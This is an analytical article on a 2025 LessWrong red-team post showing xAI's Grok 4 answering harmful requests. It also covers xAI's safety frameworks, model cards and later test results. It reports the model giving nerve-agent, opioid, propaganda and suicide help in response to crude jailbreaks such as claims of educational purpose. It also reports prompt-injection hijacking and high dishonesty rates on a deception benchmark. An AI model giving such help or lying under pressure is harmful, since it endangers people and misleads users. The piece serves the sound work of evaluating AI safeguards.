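# The LessWrong critique of Grok 4's safety guardrails at launch

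## What the post tested and what it found

In July 2025 a pseudonymous tester, Eleventh Hour, published *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in the risks of AI. The tester reported that Grok 4, a chatbot model xAI had released on 9 July, gave detailed help with chemical weapons, illegal drugs, suicide and other serious harms in response to little more than a request. Technology journalists covered the post within days. Commenters argued about whether a chatbot's compliance with such requests has much to do with the larger dangers of AI.

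xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now the AI division of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk and several researchers presented Grok 4 in a late-night livestream, which Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes. Musk first rated the model above almost all graduate students, a few minutes later put it at PhD level in everything, and a minute after that said it was better than PhD level. Nobody on the stream mentioned that Grok had spent part of the previous day producing antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the written announcement, covers benchmark scores, training hardware and the model's ability to search the web and the social network X. It has no section on safety, and xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a developer's published report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards), as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released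 xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. Eleventh Hour noticed the missing card too, but did not bring up xAI's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks.

xAI advertised Grok as a source of "unfiltered answers", according to Creative Collaboration's *Grok 4 passes Claude, DeepSeek in LLM rankings despite safety concerns* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article. Eleventh Hour had no quarrel with that as far as pornography or politically incorrect opinions go. The complaint was about help with killing people.

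### How developers stop a chatbot from helping

A safeguard, or guardrail, is anything a developer adds to stop a model giving harmful help. There are roughly three places to put one.

The deepest safeguard is refusal training, which works on the model itself. The developer rewards the model for declining certain kinds of request until refusal becomes part of its behavior wherever it runs.

The next layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message and can rewrite in an afternoon. On 15 July, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that xAI had changed Grok 4's prompts because the model, when users asked for its surname, had been searching the internet and finding the MechaHitler meme. The weakness of this layer is that a model does not execute instructions the way a computer executes code. An article in the AI Incident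 Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, describes system prompts as guidelines that can nudge a model but not control it.

The third layer is a filter, a separate check outside the model. An input filter blocks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter inspects the answer before the user sees it. Eleventh Hour's post triggered this sort of check itself. LessWrong uses language models to screen new members' first posts for spam, and a LessWrong staff member wrote in the comments that OpenAI's service had refused to process this one and returned a usage policy error.

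An outside tester who gets a harmful answer can tell that everything xAI had in place let that request through, but can't tell from the answer alone whether the refusal training was weak, the system prompt was permissive or the filter was missing.

### The seven requests

Eleventh Hour, a long-time LessWrong reader with a new account, ran the tests on 10 and 11 July. The post appeared between 11 and 15 July, the date of the first of its two updates on xAI's later changes.

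The tests were deliberately simple. Every major AI system yields to jailbreaks, prompts built to get a model past its safeguards, if the user tries hard enough, as Eleventh Hour conceded. The tester therefore avoided role-play, elaborate philosophical set-ups, social engineering, and starting with innocent questions and escalating. The most complicated techniques were a weak claim of educational purpose and an instruction to ignore extraneous instructions, which is why Eleventh Hour summed up the charge as "There is no jail to break out of."

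"Simply asked" is slightly too strong. Telling a model to disregard other instructions is a jailbreak, though about the crudest one there is, and the post does not make clear which cases involved it. Some requests were also indirect. One referred to a nerve agent by a code instead of its usual name, the opioid request referred back to a substance from earlier in the conversation, and the suicide request never mentioned suicide. None of this is clever, but a crude keyword filter could have missed some of these requests.

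Two of the seven cases concerned nerve agents. For the first, Grok 4 produced several pages of production instructions, including working conditions, purification and protective equipment. The post reproduces a redacted fragment. For the second, Grok 4 warned of extreme toxicity, then gave comparable detail. Eleventh Hour acknowledged that the previous model, Grok 3, had done the same under some conditions, but was alarmed that a more capable model did it without a jailbreak. The OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, collects press coverage of chemical-weapon instructions from Grok 3.

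The third case concerned an illegal opioid. Grok 4's response included a note that nobody can legally get the starting materials without a licence, but it also gave a procedure and expected yields. In the fourth case, Grok 4 produced a long piece of extremist propaganda in Arabic, with calls for mass terrorism and genocide. Here too, Grok 3 had complied under most conditions. Unlike the output in the weapons cases, the propaganda is itself the finished product, so this evidence can be judged without checking whether a recipe is accurate.

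When asked about nuclear weapons, Grok 4 gave an overview that assumed the reader already had weapons-grade plutonium. The answer included a note that it omitted classified details and precise measurements to prevent misuse. Eleventh Hour admitted that the answer was "obviously not very actionable" and ranked it least severe, but maintained that a responsible model should refuse all requests of this kind.

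The sixth case, help with growing the bacterium that causes plague, has the least evidence behind it. Eleventh Hour wrote that Grok 4 was willing to assist but quoted none of its answer, and according to the Mashable article that Creative Collaboration reposted, the model failed to find enough information to do it. Yet Eleventh Hour drew the post's largest conclusion from this case, that nothing would reasonably stop Grok 4 from assisting with advanced biological weapons. Eleventh Hour listed those weapons, malicious code and child safety as the three areas not tested. The conclusion may be a good guess, but the plague request does little to support it.

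In the last case, Grok 4 interpreted an indirect request as asking for a way to die and gave step-by-step instructions. Eleventh Hour remarked that some compassion would have served a suicidal person better.

The author judged the seven answers on two scales and did not give a single overall ranking. The suicide answer ranked worst for immediate harm, as "perhaps most disturbing" and the most direct danger, while biological weapons ranked worst for the number of possible deaths. The first judgement has much better support, because a person in crisis needs no laboratory or further expertise to act on the answer, so the harm does not depend on whether the model is good at chemistry.

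### Does the model "know"?

Grok 4 reasons in text before answering, and the app shows the user a condensed version of that text. In a sample from xAI's announcement, a minute of work to find a popular post about a word puzzle appears as a list of searches separated by short bullet points.

Eleventh Hour's central inference from these summaries was that the failures did not come from an inability to recognise harmful content. Eleventh Hour wrote that the model "knows exactly what it's being asked to do" and seems not to care. In the first nerve-agent case, the summary correctly identified the substance, described its manufacture as dangerous and illegal, and raised the option of giving historical or general information instead of detailed steps. The answer then gave detailed steps. The opioid summary likewise identified the drug as a controlled substance that is illegal to make without a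 licence, and in the nuclear case Grok 4 acknowledged that such a guide was dangerous and legally restricted.

The first half of that inference is reasonable. If the summary contains the words "dangerous and illegal", that is strong evidence that the model had not classified the weapons request as harmless.

The summary does not show whether the model "does not care", because it does not explain why the model proposed staying general and then gave pages of specifics. Later reasoning may have overturned the proposal and been left out of the summary. The written reasoning may have had little influence on the answer. Or training may have taught the model to note a risk and carry on. Eleventh Hour saw only summaries and could not tell which explanation was right. The full reasoning might not have settled it either, since the model generates that text too, and it may not accurately describe what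 produced the answer.

A more mundane explanation than indifference is that the model hadn't been trained enough to refuse requests it recognized as harmful. *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025), by the security company SplxAI, offers some support for this. It found that Grok 4 failed most of SplxAI's safety benchmarks with no protective instructions, and reported an alignment score of 98% after SplxAI's own tool strengthened the system prompt. SplxAI sells that tool, which is a reason to be skeptical of the 98%. Still, if better instructions can get a model to refuse the right requests, the model must already have had some ability to identify them.

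The evidence that Grok 4 recognised dangers and continued anyway is also patchier than the post's conclusion suggests. Eleventh Hour quoted no reasoning for the propaganda and suicide cases. In the plague case, the summary showed Grok 4 searching X for xAI announcements, which baffled the tester. The search had nothing to do with bacteria, and the summary doesn't show Grok 4 recognising a danger. The xAI statement that Willison recorded a few days later may explain the search. According to the statement, Grok 4 responded to questions about what it thought by searching for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic, in order to align itself with the company. The plague search looks like the same behaviour, though nobody has confirmed the connection.

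### How much seven answers can prove

The post reports seven requests and seven harmful answers, but not how many requests Eleventh Hour made in total or how often Grok 4 refused.

Suppose for a moment that these seven were the only attempts, that they were independent of one another, and that they were typical of the requests a model ought to refuse. Call the share of such requests that the model answers its answer rate. If Grok 4's true answer rate were 5%, the chance of seven answers in seven tries would be

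0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.0000000008,

or about 8 in 10 billion. On those assumptions a working set of safeguards with the odd leak is out of the question. Even then, though, the data would not show that the model answers everything. With an answer rate of 65%, seven out of seven would still happen about one time in twenty.

This result depends mostly on the assumptions. If a tester tries each request up to 20 times and reports it once it succeeds, the same 5% answer rate gives a chance of at least one success per request of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance of succeeding on all seven is then about 4.5%, more than 50 million times higher than before, with no change in the model. If a tester instead tries 140 different requests once each and writes up the successes, the expected number of successes at 5% is seven.

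Nothing in the post suggests that Eleventh Hour made 140 attempts, and Eleventh Hour sounds surprised at how little effort was needed. But even a few retries per request would make success on all seven much more likely. At an answer rate of 30%, the probability of seven straight successes is about 1 in 4,600. With up to three tries per request, the probability of getting all seven answered rises to about 1 in 19.

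There is some evidence that the wording was also chosen deliberately. In the comments, Eleventh Hour linked to a further self-harm example and explained that it had been optimised to be short and to work on the first turn. This is a sensible way to demonstrate a weakness but a poor way to estimate how often it appears, because a tuned prompt will work more often than the average one. It is also doubtful that the requests were independent. The opioid request came in the middle of a conversation that had earlier touched on tariffs, and what a model has already written affects what it writes next. The post does not specify whether the other requests each started in a fresh chat.

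Repeating the runs and sending the same prompts to rival models would have helped. The Creative Collaboration repost mentions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots have specific safeguards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but Eleventh Hour reported no side-by-side test. The closest thing is a loose comparison in *AI #125*, where the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that even DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that is easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes requires a jailbreak. Barak gave no figures, and he works for a competitor, which he said made him hesitate to post. However, another article in the AI Incident Database recounts a test in which Anthropic got a model to help plan attacks with only several retries or a flimsy pretext, such as a claim that the request was for research, which is about as flimsy as a claim of educational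 purpose. Grok 4 may well have been worse than its rivals, but the post can't show by how much.

The post also did not report that a chemist, biologist or weapons specialist had checked whether the answers were right. A model can give wrong temperatures and reaction times that still make a text look expert. Eleventh Hour's description of "expert-level guidance" relies on Musk's PhD claim from the launch, which was a sales pitch. The lack of an expert check matters for judging how much harm the weapons answers could have done, but not for whether Grok 4 should have refused, and it matters little for the propaganda or suicide cases.

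The post's claim about effort still holds. One person with a $30 subscription spent two days on the model and found serious failures in several unrelated categories, using prompts that took no skill to write. Even if some refusals went unreported, that would not undo the claim, since anyone looking for harmful help can also ask twice. The claim that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards "whatsoever" depends on how often the model answered harmful requests. To support it, Eleventh Hour would have needed to fix a list of requests in advance, try each one in several fresh runs, and count the refusals.

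## The case that xAI broke its safety commitments

Eleventh Hour never accused xAI of breaking a promise. Journalists and other critics did, and they were partly right. They pointed to a 2024 international pledge that xAI had signed and to the company's own draft safety framework from early 2025.

### What xAI had signed up to

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that xAI and fifteen other companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul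 Summit*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to explain publicly any later change in its approach.

xAI published its framework on 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened, with every page marked "draft". In it xAI wrote that "We train Grok to robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious malicious use. It stated an intention to build adequate safeguards into Grok before general release, and a plan to publish an updated version within three months. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the Seoul signatories, xAI among them, had not met every part of the pledge.

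Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the three months ran out on 10 May with no update. Grok 4 came out 60 days later, still with no update and no model card, and within two days it had given Eleventh Hour pages of instructions for making a nerve agent. This looks bad because xAI had pledged to assess its models before release and to hold back any it couldn't make safe enough. It was selling what it called the smartest AI in the world, but it had published no safety test results and set no thresholds.

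### The criticism in July

Researchers at two competitors publicly criticized xAI in mid-July. In posts quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major AI companies. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible".

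Barak's thread, which thezvi reproduced, covers much more than the chemical-weapons answers. Barak complained that xAI had released no information about dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give real help with severe harm, usually with its safeguards removed. He thought it unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he thought tried to amplify the existing problem of emotional dependence on chatbots. He argued that everyday safety and catastrophic risk, which people like to separate, both require a company to evaluate its models, publish what it finds, work on mitigations and keep monitoring after release. In his view, an industry that doesn't practise these steps on everyday problems will be unready for catastrophic risks.

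Barak and Marks were judging xAI by industry custom, but both Google and Barak's employer, OpenAI, had released models without a card on launch day. Marks conceded that both companies "have issues", but argued that they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented it. The distinction holds for documentation. Nolan found no published safety testing for earlier versions of Grok either, and xAI did not answer when asked whether a card for Grok 4 existed or would follow. Marks also claimed that xAI did nothing to assess safety, which an outsider could not know and which Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, denied.

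The case that xAI broke its commitments is weaker on model cards, where it did less than its rivals but had also promised less. At a White House meeting in July 2023, several leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, promised a safety report with every major release that advanced the state of the art. As Nolan noted, xAI never publicly agreed to this.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies do about safety, wrote in July that xAI's draft framework was unusually thin and wasn't a real safety plan, and that the update xAI had promised was two months overdue. He also wrote that xAI had done nothing else about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. He said he rarely criticised xAI because it did so little that there was hardly anything to write about. A LessWrong commenter who thought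 such frameworks were close to powerless still agreed that missing the deadline counted against the company.

### Reading the draft closely

The missed deadline is the easiest part of the case to establish. xAI published the update on 20 August, 102 days late. It had only written "plan to release", but it broke a promise, because it had named a date and publishing its own document didn't depend on unsolved science.

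The draft's safeguards, however, may not have applied to Grok 4. On the first page, xAI limited the document to future models "not currently in development" and, for simplicity, used the name "Grok" to mean only those models. Taken literally, then, "We train Grok to robustly refuse" describes training systems that xAI had not started to develop, which is nonsense. Most readers would take it as a description of how xAI treats its chatbot, and would have been startled by Eleventh Hour's results. As a commitment, though, it covers Grok 4 only if nobody was developing Grok 4 on 10 February 2025.

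xAI was probably already developing Grok 4 when it published the draft. In a data disclosure attached to the December 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) dated the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024. It gave the same date for Grok 3, so it may have been dating a shared base model rather than the start of work on Grok 4 itself. The earliest model listed that began training after the draft came out is Grok 4.1, around May 2025. By those dates, the draft covered none of the models that xAI released before it replaced the draft. The critics could not have known this in July, but they could have read the draft's statement of its scope.

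Even for a model it did cover, the draft would have been hard to enforce. xAI wrote that it "intended" to put in adequate safeguards, and defined adequate as keeping benchmark scores within stated thresholds, but it left the thresholds blank. The entry for a test of practical virology skills is "X%", with 15% offered as an example and a note that expert virologists average 22.1%. xAI put off choosing the actual figures until a future version.

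*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) says that xAI's framework committed it to share evaluation results, and cites the missing model card as a failure to follow through. This also overstates the commitment. The framework lists benchmark results among the things xAI "may publish", and the item refers to sharing them with "relevant audiences", which need not include the public.

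So people who had read the draft had good reason to expect better safeguards on Grok 4 than xAI provided, but the company had not bound itself to provide any.

Breaking the Seoul pledge is harder to excuse, since the pledge has no exemption for models already in training. It required signatories to set thresholds, and xAI launched Grok 4 without any. xAI can't have crossed a threshold it never set, but it had agreed to set one, so the critics have a stronger case here than with the line about refusals. Other signatories also fell short. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that by late 2025, eight of the then twenty signatories had published no framework.

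### The limits xAI set in August

The version that xAI (2025) released on 20 August finally set numerical limits. xAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had compiled harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry, and a model was fit to deploy only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. The other limit was that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test that compares what a model asserts under pressure to lie with what it answers when asked neutrally. In one MASK item, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and a would-be visitor asks about living mammoths.

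xAI also described a "basic refusal policy" for all its public models. They were to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm to others. This is narrower than it first sounds. Eleventh Hour's suicide request falls outside it, because the person at risk is the user. And xAI gave itself a new exception to its stricter safeguards against mass-casualty weapons, for information that anyone can easily find, for instance with an internet search. The draft had made exceptions only for vetted users.

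In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman mainly objected to using MASK to test whether humans might lose control of a model. MASK measures whether a model will say false things when a prompt pushes it to, which has little to do with whether it pursues goals of its own. A model hiding such goals would have a strong incentive to behave well on a test, and an honest model could still have bad goals. He also thought the limit on lying was absurdly loose, and looser than it looks, because the answers that aren't lies include evasions and refusals. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass even if it was honest no more often than Grok 2.

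He was less critical of the 1-in-20 limit, which he considered on the right track but ineffective. xAI did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. It also planned to measure the rate on a fixed set of questions, even though a user who finds one jailbreak that works on everything can use it every time. He did not believe xAI's claim that its security would stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models. On the day xAI made that claim, reports appeared that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. xAI had not replied when he reposted *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on Substack a week later.

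Stelling and colleagues scored the August version against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. xAI got 16% overall, just under the median of 18% for twelve companies. It came last on risk treatment, which covers what a company will do to reduce its risks, with 5%. They also found that xAI had weakened the draft without clear justification. xAI had dropped a commitment to have outside testers attack Grok's safeguards, and had changed a statement that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat to say that it "may". The Seoul text requires companies to explain such changes, so xAI appears to have broken a second promise, though this one drew far less attention than the deadline.

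Stelling and colleagues and Stein-Perlman also noted that xAI had dropped the draft's benchmark thresholds. This matters less than it sounds, because the thresholds were only examples, and Stein-Perlman found it unclear whether xAI meant them as limits on a model's knowledge or on its answers to users with safeguards on. Some would have been unworkable as limits on knowledge. The example for a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology was 65%, and GPT-4 had already scored 82.2%.

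### Grok Code Fast 1

About a week after setting the new limits, xAI released a model that exceeded one of them. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% for xAI's new coding model, above the limit of 50%.

xAI did not acknowledge in the card that it had exceeded its own limit. It argued that the model was built for coding inside other software, that few people would use it as a general assistant, and that the result therefore raised no serious concerns at present. It added that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking, and so posed a low overall risk. It even suggested that safety training might be partly to blame for the lying, since that training had taught the model to answer anything that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited.

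Stein-Perlman replied that the limit had no conditions about a model's purpose or abilities. That is true of the sentence that sets the limit, but elsewhere in the framework xAI allowed that the benefits of a particular release might outweigh the risk indicated by a benchmark. xAI could have made that argument, but in the card it argued that the result didn't matter much. It also wrote there that people could use the model for general chat, which undercuts the main excuse. This charge needs the least interpretation of all those against xAI, because the company chose the test and the limit and published the failing score itself.

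The card reports better results on refusals. With its safety instructions in place, the model answered none of the harmful requests in xAI's own test set, even with jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks carried out step by step with software tools, the answer rate was 17%. The AgentHarm figure is more relevant for a model meant to work with tools.

### From numbers to judgement

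xAI rewrote the framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with California's new law on frontier AI. xAI kept both numerical limits, the basic refusal policy and the list of things it "may" publish. The main change was to the definition of a catastrophe. xAI had focused on events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. It now adopted the law's definition, which starts at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured and also covers a model that escapes its developer's control. The law raised the stakes of missing a limit as well. According to Stelling and colleagues, it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it's unclear what would count as a violation.

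Six months later, in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced both numerical limits with a general test of whether a model's risks are acceptable, borrowing much of its structure from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some of the language is firmer than before. xAI wrote that it "will only proceed" with a model if it judges the risks acceptable, and made that judgement a precondition for public release. But the document gives no figures for the thresholds and risk tiers it mentions, and does not explain why xAI dropped the old ones. Outsiders therefore can't compare a model's score with a stated limit, as Stein-Perlman did to catch Grok Code Fast 1.

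By contrast, xAI made its written policy on refusals stricter. It now says its models should decline requests that show clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity", and it has removed the exception for easily found information. Dual-use work has both legitimate and harmful applications, so if Grok followed the policy literally, it would refuse many ordinary biologists and security engineers. xAI presumably means something narrower, but it doesn't define the term.

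xAI also removed the list of things it might publish. It now commits to documenting the results of its risk assessments, but does not specify who can read them.

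## xAI's account: testing, filters and the August model card

xAI published no safety results for Grok 4 until 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch. Before then, its best-known defender was Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI. As Nolan reported, Hendrycks wrote on X that the company had run dangerous capability evaluations on Grok 4. He didn't give the results.

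This answers critics who thought xAI had done no testing, but it doesn't answer Eleventh Hour's criticism. Such evaluations don't test whether a model refuses, so xAI could have run them and still released a model that helps anyone who asks. If the scores were high, the launch is harder to defend, because xAI would have known that the model needed strong safeguards. Marks, the Anthropic researcher, wondered which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for extra protection, but in July nobody outside the company could tell.

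### The July fixes

xAI's own statement in mid-July dealt with two other faults, the "surname" answer and the searches for Elon Musk's views. Willison tracked down the changes to the system prompt. xAI told Grok 4 to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later strengthened that line. The company published the new wording and promised to keep monitoring. The statement did not mention weapons or suicide.

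xAI was working on those too, though what is known about it comes from Eleventh Hour. According to an update of 15 July to *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, xAI had added rudimentary keyword filters that blocked some chemical, biological and self-harm queries. They stopped none of the methods in the post, some of which had avoided the obvious words anyway. By the next day Eleventh Hour had spoken briefly with Vincent Stark of xAI's safety staff and passed on further findings, but saw no additional safeguards.

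In the comments, Eleventh Hour added that the behavior wasn't intentional and that classifiers (programs that sort requests into allowed and forbidden) were meant to catch such requests, but "they just work poorly". Eleventh Hour gave no source for this, although the conversation with Stark is an obvious candidate. If this is right, xAI planned a safeguard and botched it, rather than deciding that Grok should help with nerve agents. That is still a weak excuse, because one person found the holes in two days, so xAI either hadn't tried plain requests on its own filters or had tried them and launched anyway.

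### What the card reports

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on the same day as the revised safety framework. To test refusals, xAI wrote a broad set of harmful queries that showed clear intent to commit crimes against people, property or society. It translated them so that the set covered English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, for a total of thousands of queries. A second model graded whether Grok 4 had refused. xAI then repeated the test with jailbreaks added to the user's message or, for developers' access, to the system prompt.

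The answer rates were between 0.00 and 0.01, with or without jailbreaks. xAI rounded to two decimal places, so 0.00 could mean any rate under 0.5%, such as 14 harmful answers in a set of 3,000 queries. On AgentHarm, the benchmark of malicious tasks done with software tools, the answer rate without jailbreaks was 0.14, or about one task in seven.

Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the August result for six languages had covered only the English prompts because of an error in the test settings.

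xAI gave most of the credit to the system prompt. With the refusal policy written into it, the model reasoned about the policy before answering and refused far more harmful requests. A warning about jailbreaks helped too. xAI didn't publish the answer rate without these instructions, so there is no way to work out how much the refusal training was contributing. SplxAI's July tests had also pointed to a model that depended heavily on its instructions.

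In addition to the prompt, xAI described input filters that used a model to judge requests, which presumably made them better than July's keyword filters. They were meant to reject several classes of request, including requests about biological and chemical weapons and self-harm. With these safeguards, xAI judged that Grok 4 presented "a low risk for malicious use and loss of control".

The card doesn't explain what went wrong in July. xAI wrote that "previous generations of Grok" had been willing to facilitate serious crime, though Grok 4 itself had been doing so six weeks earlier. The card's results are for the versions available in August, so they can't show that Eleventh Hour was wrong about the launch version.

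The framework published that day set a limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, but xAI didn't report a score on that measure. The rates of 0.00 to 0.01 are well under the limit, but they come from a different set of questions. xAI also reported no red-teaming of the safeguards, in which people try to find new ways past them. It tested jailbreaks by adding them to a fixed set of queries, but a real attacker can read the refusal and try something else.

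### Why the safeguards had to work

A company can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of giving dangerous help, or because safeguards stop it. xAI made the first argument about nuclear weapons without testing the model in that area, reasoning that governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials. It relied partly on the same argument for hacking, citing outside tests that put Grok 4 below a human professional. Stein-Perlman noticed that the card had originally named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester. xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing the change or updating the card's date. He didn't know why, but found it somewhat suspicious that xAI had kept the claim without the tester's name.

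xAI could not use that argument for biology. With safeguards removed, the developer version of Grok 4 scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the practical virology test from the February draft, and the consumer version scored 71%. Experts averaged 22.1%. On BioLP-Bench, which involves finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, the developer version scored 47% and experts scored 38.4%.

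These comparisons slightly favor the model. xAI used only the text questions from the virology test, which also includes questions with images, and it later acknowledged that such baselines probably underestimate experts who know the specific problem well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists Grok 4's virology score as 55% instead of 60%, without explanation. Even 55% is about two and a half times the expert average. xAI treated the results as a reason to put filters on all its products, although answering test questions is very different from making a weapon. Its conclusion that the risk was low therefore depended on the safeguards working.

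### The February limits

The scores look even worse next to xAI's draft framework from February, which gave example limits for six tests related to misuse. Grok 4 exceeded all six. The table gives scores for the developer version with safeguards removed. The ProtocolQA score comes from the Grok 4.1 card because xAI left it out of the August card.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
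| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 60% |
| BioLP-Bench (errors in lab procedures) | 20% | 47% |
| ProtocolQA (repairing lab procedures) | 50% | 76% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | 79% |

The virology score is four times the example limit, and the consumer version's 71% is nearly five times.

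This probably wasn't a breach, because the numbers were only examples and the draft probably didn't cover Grok 4.

Even if xAI had adopted the figures and applied them to Grok 4, it isn't clear that these scores are the right ones to compare with the limits. The draft says the tests measure both a model's dual-use capability and its resistance to helping with mass violence, and a test of resistance needs the safeguards on. The draft's definition of adequate safeguards also depends on the scores staying within the limits, which makes most sense if the safeguards are on during the test. A good filter would block many of the virology questions and lower the score, perhaps below 15%. This reading also explains why xAI picked 15% when the best models were already at 35.4% in January 2025. xAI hasn't published Grok 4's scores with safeguards on, so nobody outside the company can check.

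The comparison does show how heavily xAI relied on its safeguards. If the company thought 15% was roughly as much virology help as a user should get, the safeguards had to block most of the model's virology ability.

### The request that still got through

Stein-Perlman reported that about a week after the model card appeared, Grok 4 still complied with a direct, one-sentence request for detailed instructions on making a chemical weapon. When he wrote this up in early September, it no longer did. His quick tests suggested that xAI was now blocking certain words and that the model sometimes refused requests it recognized as harmful. He couldn't reconcile xAI's claims with what he had found the week before. He guessed that the test set was unrealistic, perhaps containing only queries that explicitly state an intent to do harm.

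That guess fits xAI's description very well. The company built its test from queries with clear criminal intent, and wrote approvingly that Grok 4 was "only refusing requests with a clear intent to commit harm". Bare requests for instructions don't express that intent, and neither do requests that claim an educational purpose, as some of Eleventh Hour's did. A model could refuse everything in xAI's test and still answer both kinds of request.

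The two results could differ widely. Suppose one in five people who want help with a serious crime say so, and the model refuses all of them but answers half of the others. The test would give an answer rate of 0.00, while the rate across all harmful requests would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

The system prompt supports this explanation. thezvi's *AI #132 Part 2* reproduces the version from around the end of August, in which xAI told Grok 4 not to assist with queries that "clearly intend" to engage in a list of harms. Making chemical weapons is on the list, but whether a plain question shows intent to make one is a judgment call. Self-harm isn't on the list, so blocking the suicide request from July would have depended on the filters. The line about drugs covers only those in the US government's Schedule I, and the opioid from July is in Schedule II. Wyatt Walls, who had published the prompt, expected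 it to deter many people but not good jailbreakers.

Timing may be part of the answer too. The new safety instructions seem to have reached the public system prompt in late August, so xAI may have tested a configuration that some users didn't have yet. Stein-Perlman also suggested that xAI might have kept its filters narrow on purpose, to block only the most important steps. That is harder to believe, because the request stopped working soon afterwards.

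xAI may still have reported its numbers honestly, but its safeguards have a gap. If the model refuses only when the user declares an intent, the filters have to catch everyone who doesn't. In this case they missed a request that any filter for chemical weapons ought to catch.

### Later Grok models

xAI's later cards are better, though the results don't improve steadily. The table shows the company's own tests. The chat figures are not strictly comparable, because xAI corrected the language error in November 2025 and used a harder set of requests from July 2026.

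| Model | Card | Harmful chat requests answered | AgentHarm tasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | under 0.5% (English only) | 14% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 5–7% | 4–14% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | under 0.5% | 30% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 1.1% | none given |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 0.93% | none given |

For Grok 4.1, xAI published the first miss rates for its input filter. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and 0% of restricted chemistry questions, after rounding. When the questions came with a prompt injection, extra text meant to manipulate the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. The model can still refuse questions that the filter misses. But with a fifth of the biology questions getting through, it would have to refuse more than three quarters of those to stay under the 1-in-20 limit. The Grok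 4.1 card doesn't include the model's refusal rate for questions the filter missed.

Grok 4.20 had an excellent score on the chat test but poor scores on the others. It completed 30% of the AgentHarm tasks. Malicious instructions planted in its tools or messages hijacked it in 33% of attempts, compared with 2% for Grok 4.

That card also contains some of the best evidence that the original refusal test was too easy. xAI used an automated tool to construct detailed scenarios that pressured a model to misbehave, and ran three of its models through them. In chat, Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 19% of cases, Grok 4.1 in 33% and Grok 4.20 in 14%. The scenarios were designed to bring out bad behavior, so the 19% rate doesn't estimate how Grok 4 treated ordinary users, but the same model had scored 0.00 on the original test in August 2025. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20's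 rate rose to 32%, twice Grok 4's. xAI attributed this to the newer model being better at following instructions.

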